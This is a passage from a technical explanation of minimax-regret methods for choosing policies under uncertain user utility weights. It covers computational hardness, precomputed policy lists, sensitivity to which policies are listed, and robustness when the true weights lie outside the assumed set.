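Regan and Boutilier cite a 2009 proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that computing a minimax-regret policy for uncertain rewards is NP-hard. Lutz and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when the goal is a single deterministic policy for a finite list of environments. They translate a logic puzzle into such a list, with one environment for each condition. The policy's actions represent true-or-false values, and a policy with zero regret exists only if some assignment of values meets every condition.

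Choosing from a finished list of policies is much easier than searching all the policies that the task allows, and much of that search can happen before the user arrives. With linear utilities, the system can compare each policy with each rival by solving a small linear program that finds the possible weights most favourable to the rival. A list of 100 policies needs 9,900 such programs. With 500 stored policies for a task with 256 states, Regan and Boutilier computed minimax regret in under 0.4 seconds on average, although finding those policies had taken up to two hours.

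Oh and Kim made the preparation faster. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of the reward space, and their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has visited them all. Its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. A quicker version follows random straight lines through the space. On the tasks with 10,697 nondominated policies, it brought the error in minimax regret below 5% in 26 seconds with about 730 policies. πWitness took 243 seconds but needed only 72 policies, which would make each later calculation faster.

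Finding a single deterministic policy is harder, but Lutz and colleagues' exact algorithm proved its answer optimal within five minutes on 9 of 13 test tasks, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

### Regret belongs to one list

A policy's maximum regret can change when another policy is added to the list. If the robot's engineers later developed a policy worth (7, 7), B's maximum regret for weights between 0.45 and 0.55 would rise from 0.05 to 1.55. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore chose to learn accurate weights for heart transplants, where the available policies change with the supply of donors and with medical practice. A small regret for one list generally gives no information about the regret for the next, but accurate weights can be reused. In their simulations, their method needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to reach the same accuracy in the weights.

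Adding a policy to the list can change the choice between two others, even if the new policy isn't chosen. Suppose the weight is between 0.4 and 0.5, and the list contains B and a policy worth (5, 5.8). The system chooses B because its maximum regret is 0.08, against 0.10 for (5, 5.8). Adding a policy worth (2, 8) raises the maximum regret of B to 0.20 and that of (5, 5.8) to 0.12, so the system switches to (5, 5.8). The new policy isn't chosen because its maximum regret is 0.5. An operator who finds this switch unacceptable can use average utility, which scores each policy separately.

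### When the true utility is outside the possible set

All these guarantees depend on W containing the user's true weights. *RIGA* (2023) proposes a common stopping rule, which is to keep asking the user questions until minimax regret falls below a tolerance, or to zero if the user wants the best solution. But if a wrong answer has removed the true weights from W, minimax regret can still fall to zero.

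If the true weights lie just outside W, a linear user loses at most slightly more than the guaranteed maximum. The extra loss is at most the distance from the true weights to the nearest weights in W, multiplied by the distance between the value vectors of the user's best policy and the selected one. For example, if the robot's range is 0.45 to 0.55 but the true weight is 0.6, B loses 0.4, although its maximum regret within that range is 0.05.

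One remedy is to let each answer rule out fewer utilities. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) adds a small allowance to each constraint, so that answers that contradict each other slightly can all be kept. If the robot's user prefers C to A, the weight on speed can be at most 0.5 with no allowance, 0.525 with an allowance of 0.5 in utility, and 0.55 with an allowance of 1. A larger allowance protects against larger mistakes in the answers, but the system then needs to ask more questions to reach the same regret.

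*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) presents a method that chooses questions by minimax regret and assumes that the answers contain random errors. Its results were only slightly worse when the assumed size of these errors was wrong. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tested the same approach with people recruited online, using the question of which COVID-19 patients should have priority. The method accepts inconsistency in a person's answers up to a threshold.

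Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much if the utility has a different form from the one assumed. After learning the weights of 26 participants' utilities, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant for ten more comparisons. The learned linear utilities matched 75.8% of the answers, or 91.2% disregarding disagreements of at most 0.1 in utility. Some of the remaining disagreements may come from careless answers, but others may reflect preferences that no linear utility can express.

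The operator can add other forms of utility to the possible set, because maximum regret is defined for any collection of utilities. Suppose the robot's user may have either a linear utility with a weight between 0.45 and 0.55 or the threshold utility from the previous section, with a required safety of at least 5.1. Under the threshold utility, A loses 10, B loses 5 and C loses nothing. The minimax-regret choice is now C, with a maximum regret of 1.05.

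This choice depends on how the operator scales the two utilities. Dividing the threshold utility by 10 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but reduces B's loss under it to 0.5, which makes B the minimax-regret choice. Scale does not affect the choice when the system uses a single estimated utility, but with several, the operator has to decide how large a loss under one is as bad as a given loss under another. The user's comparisons between policies cannot determine this.
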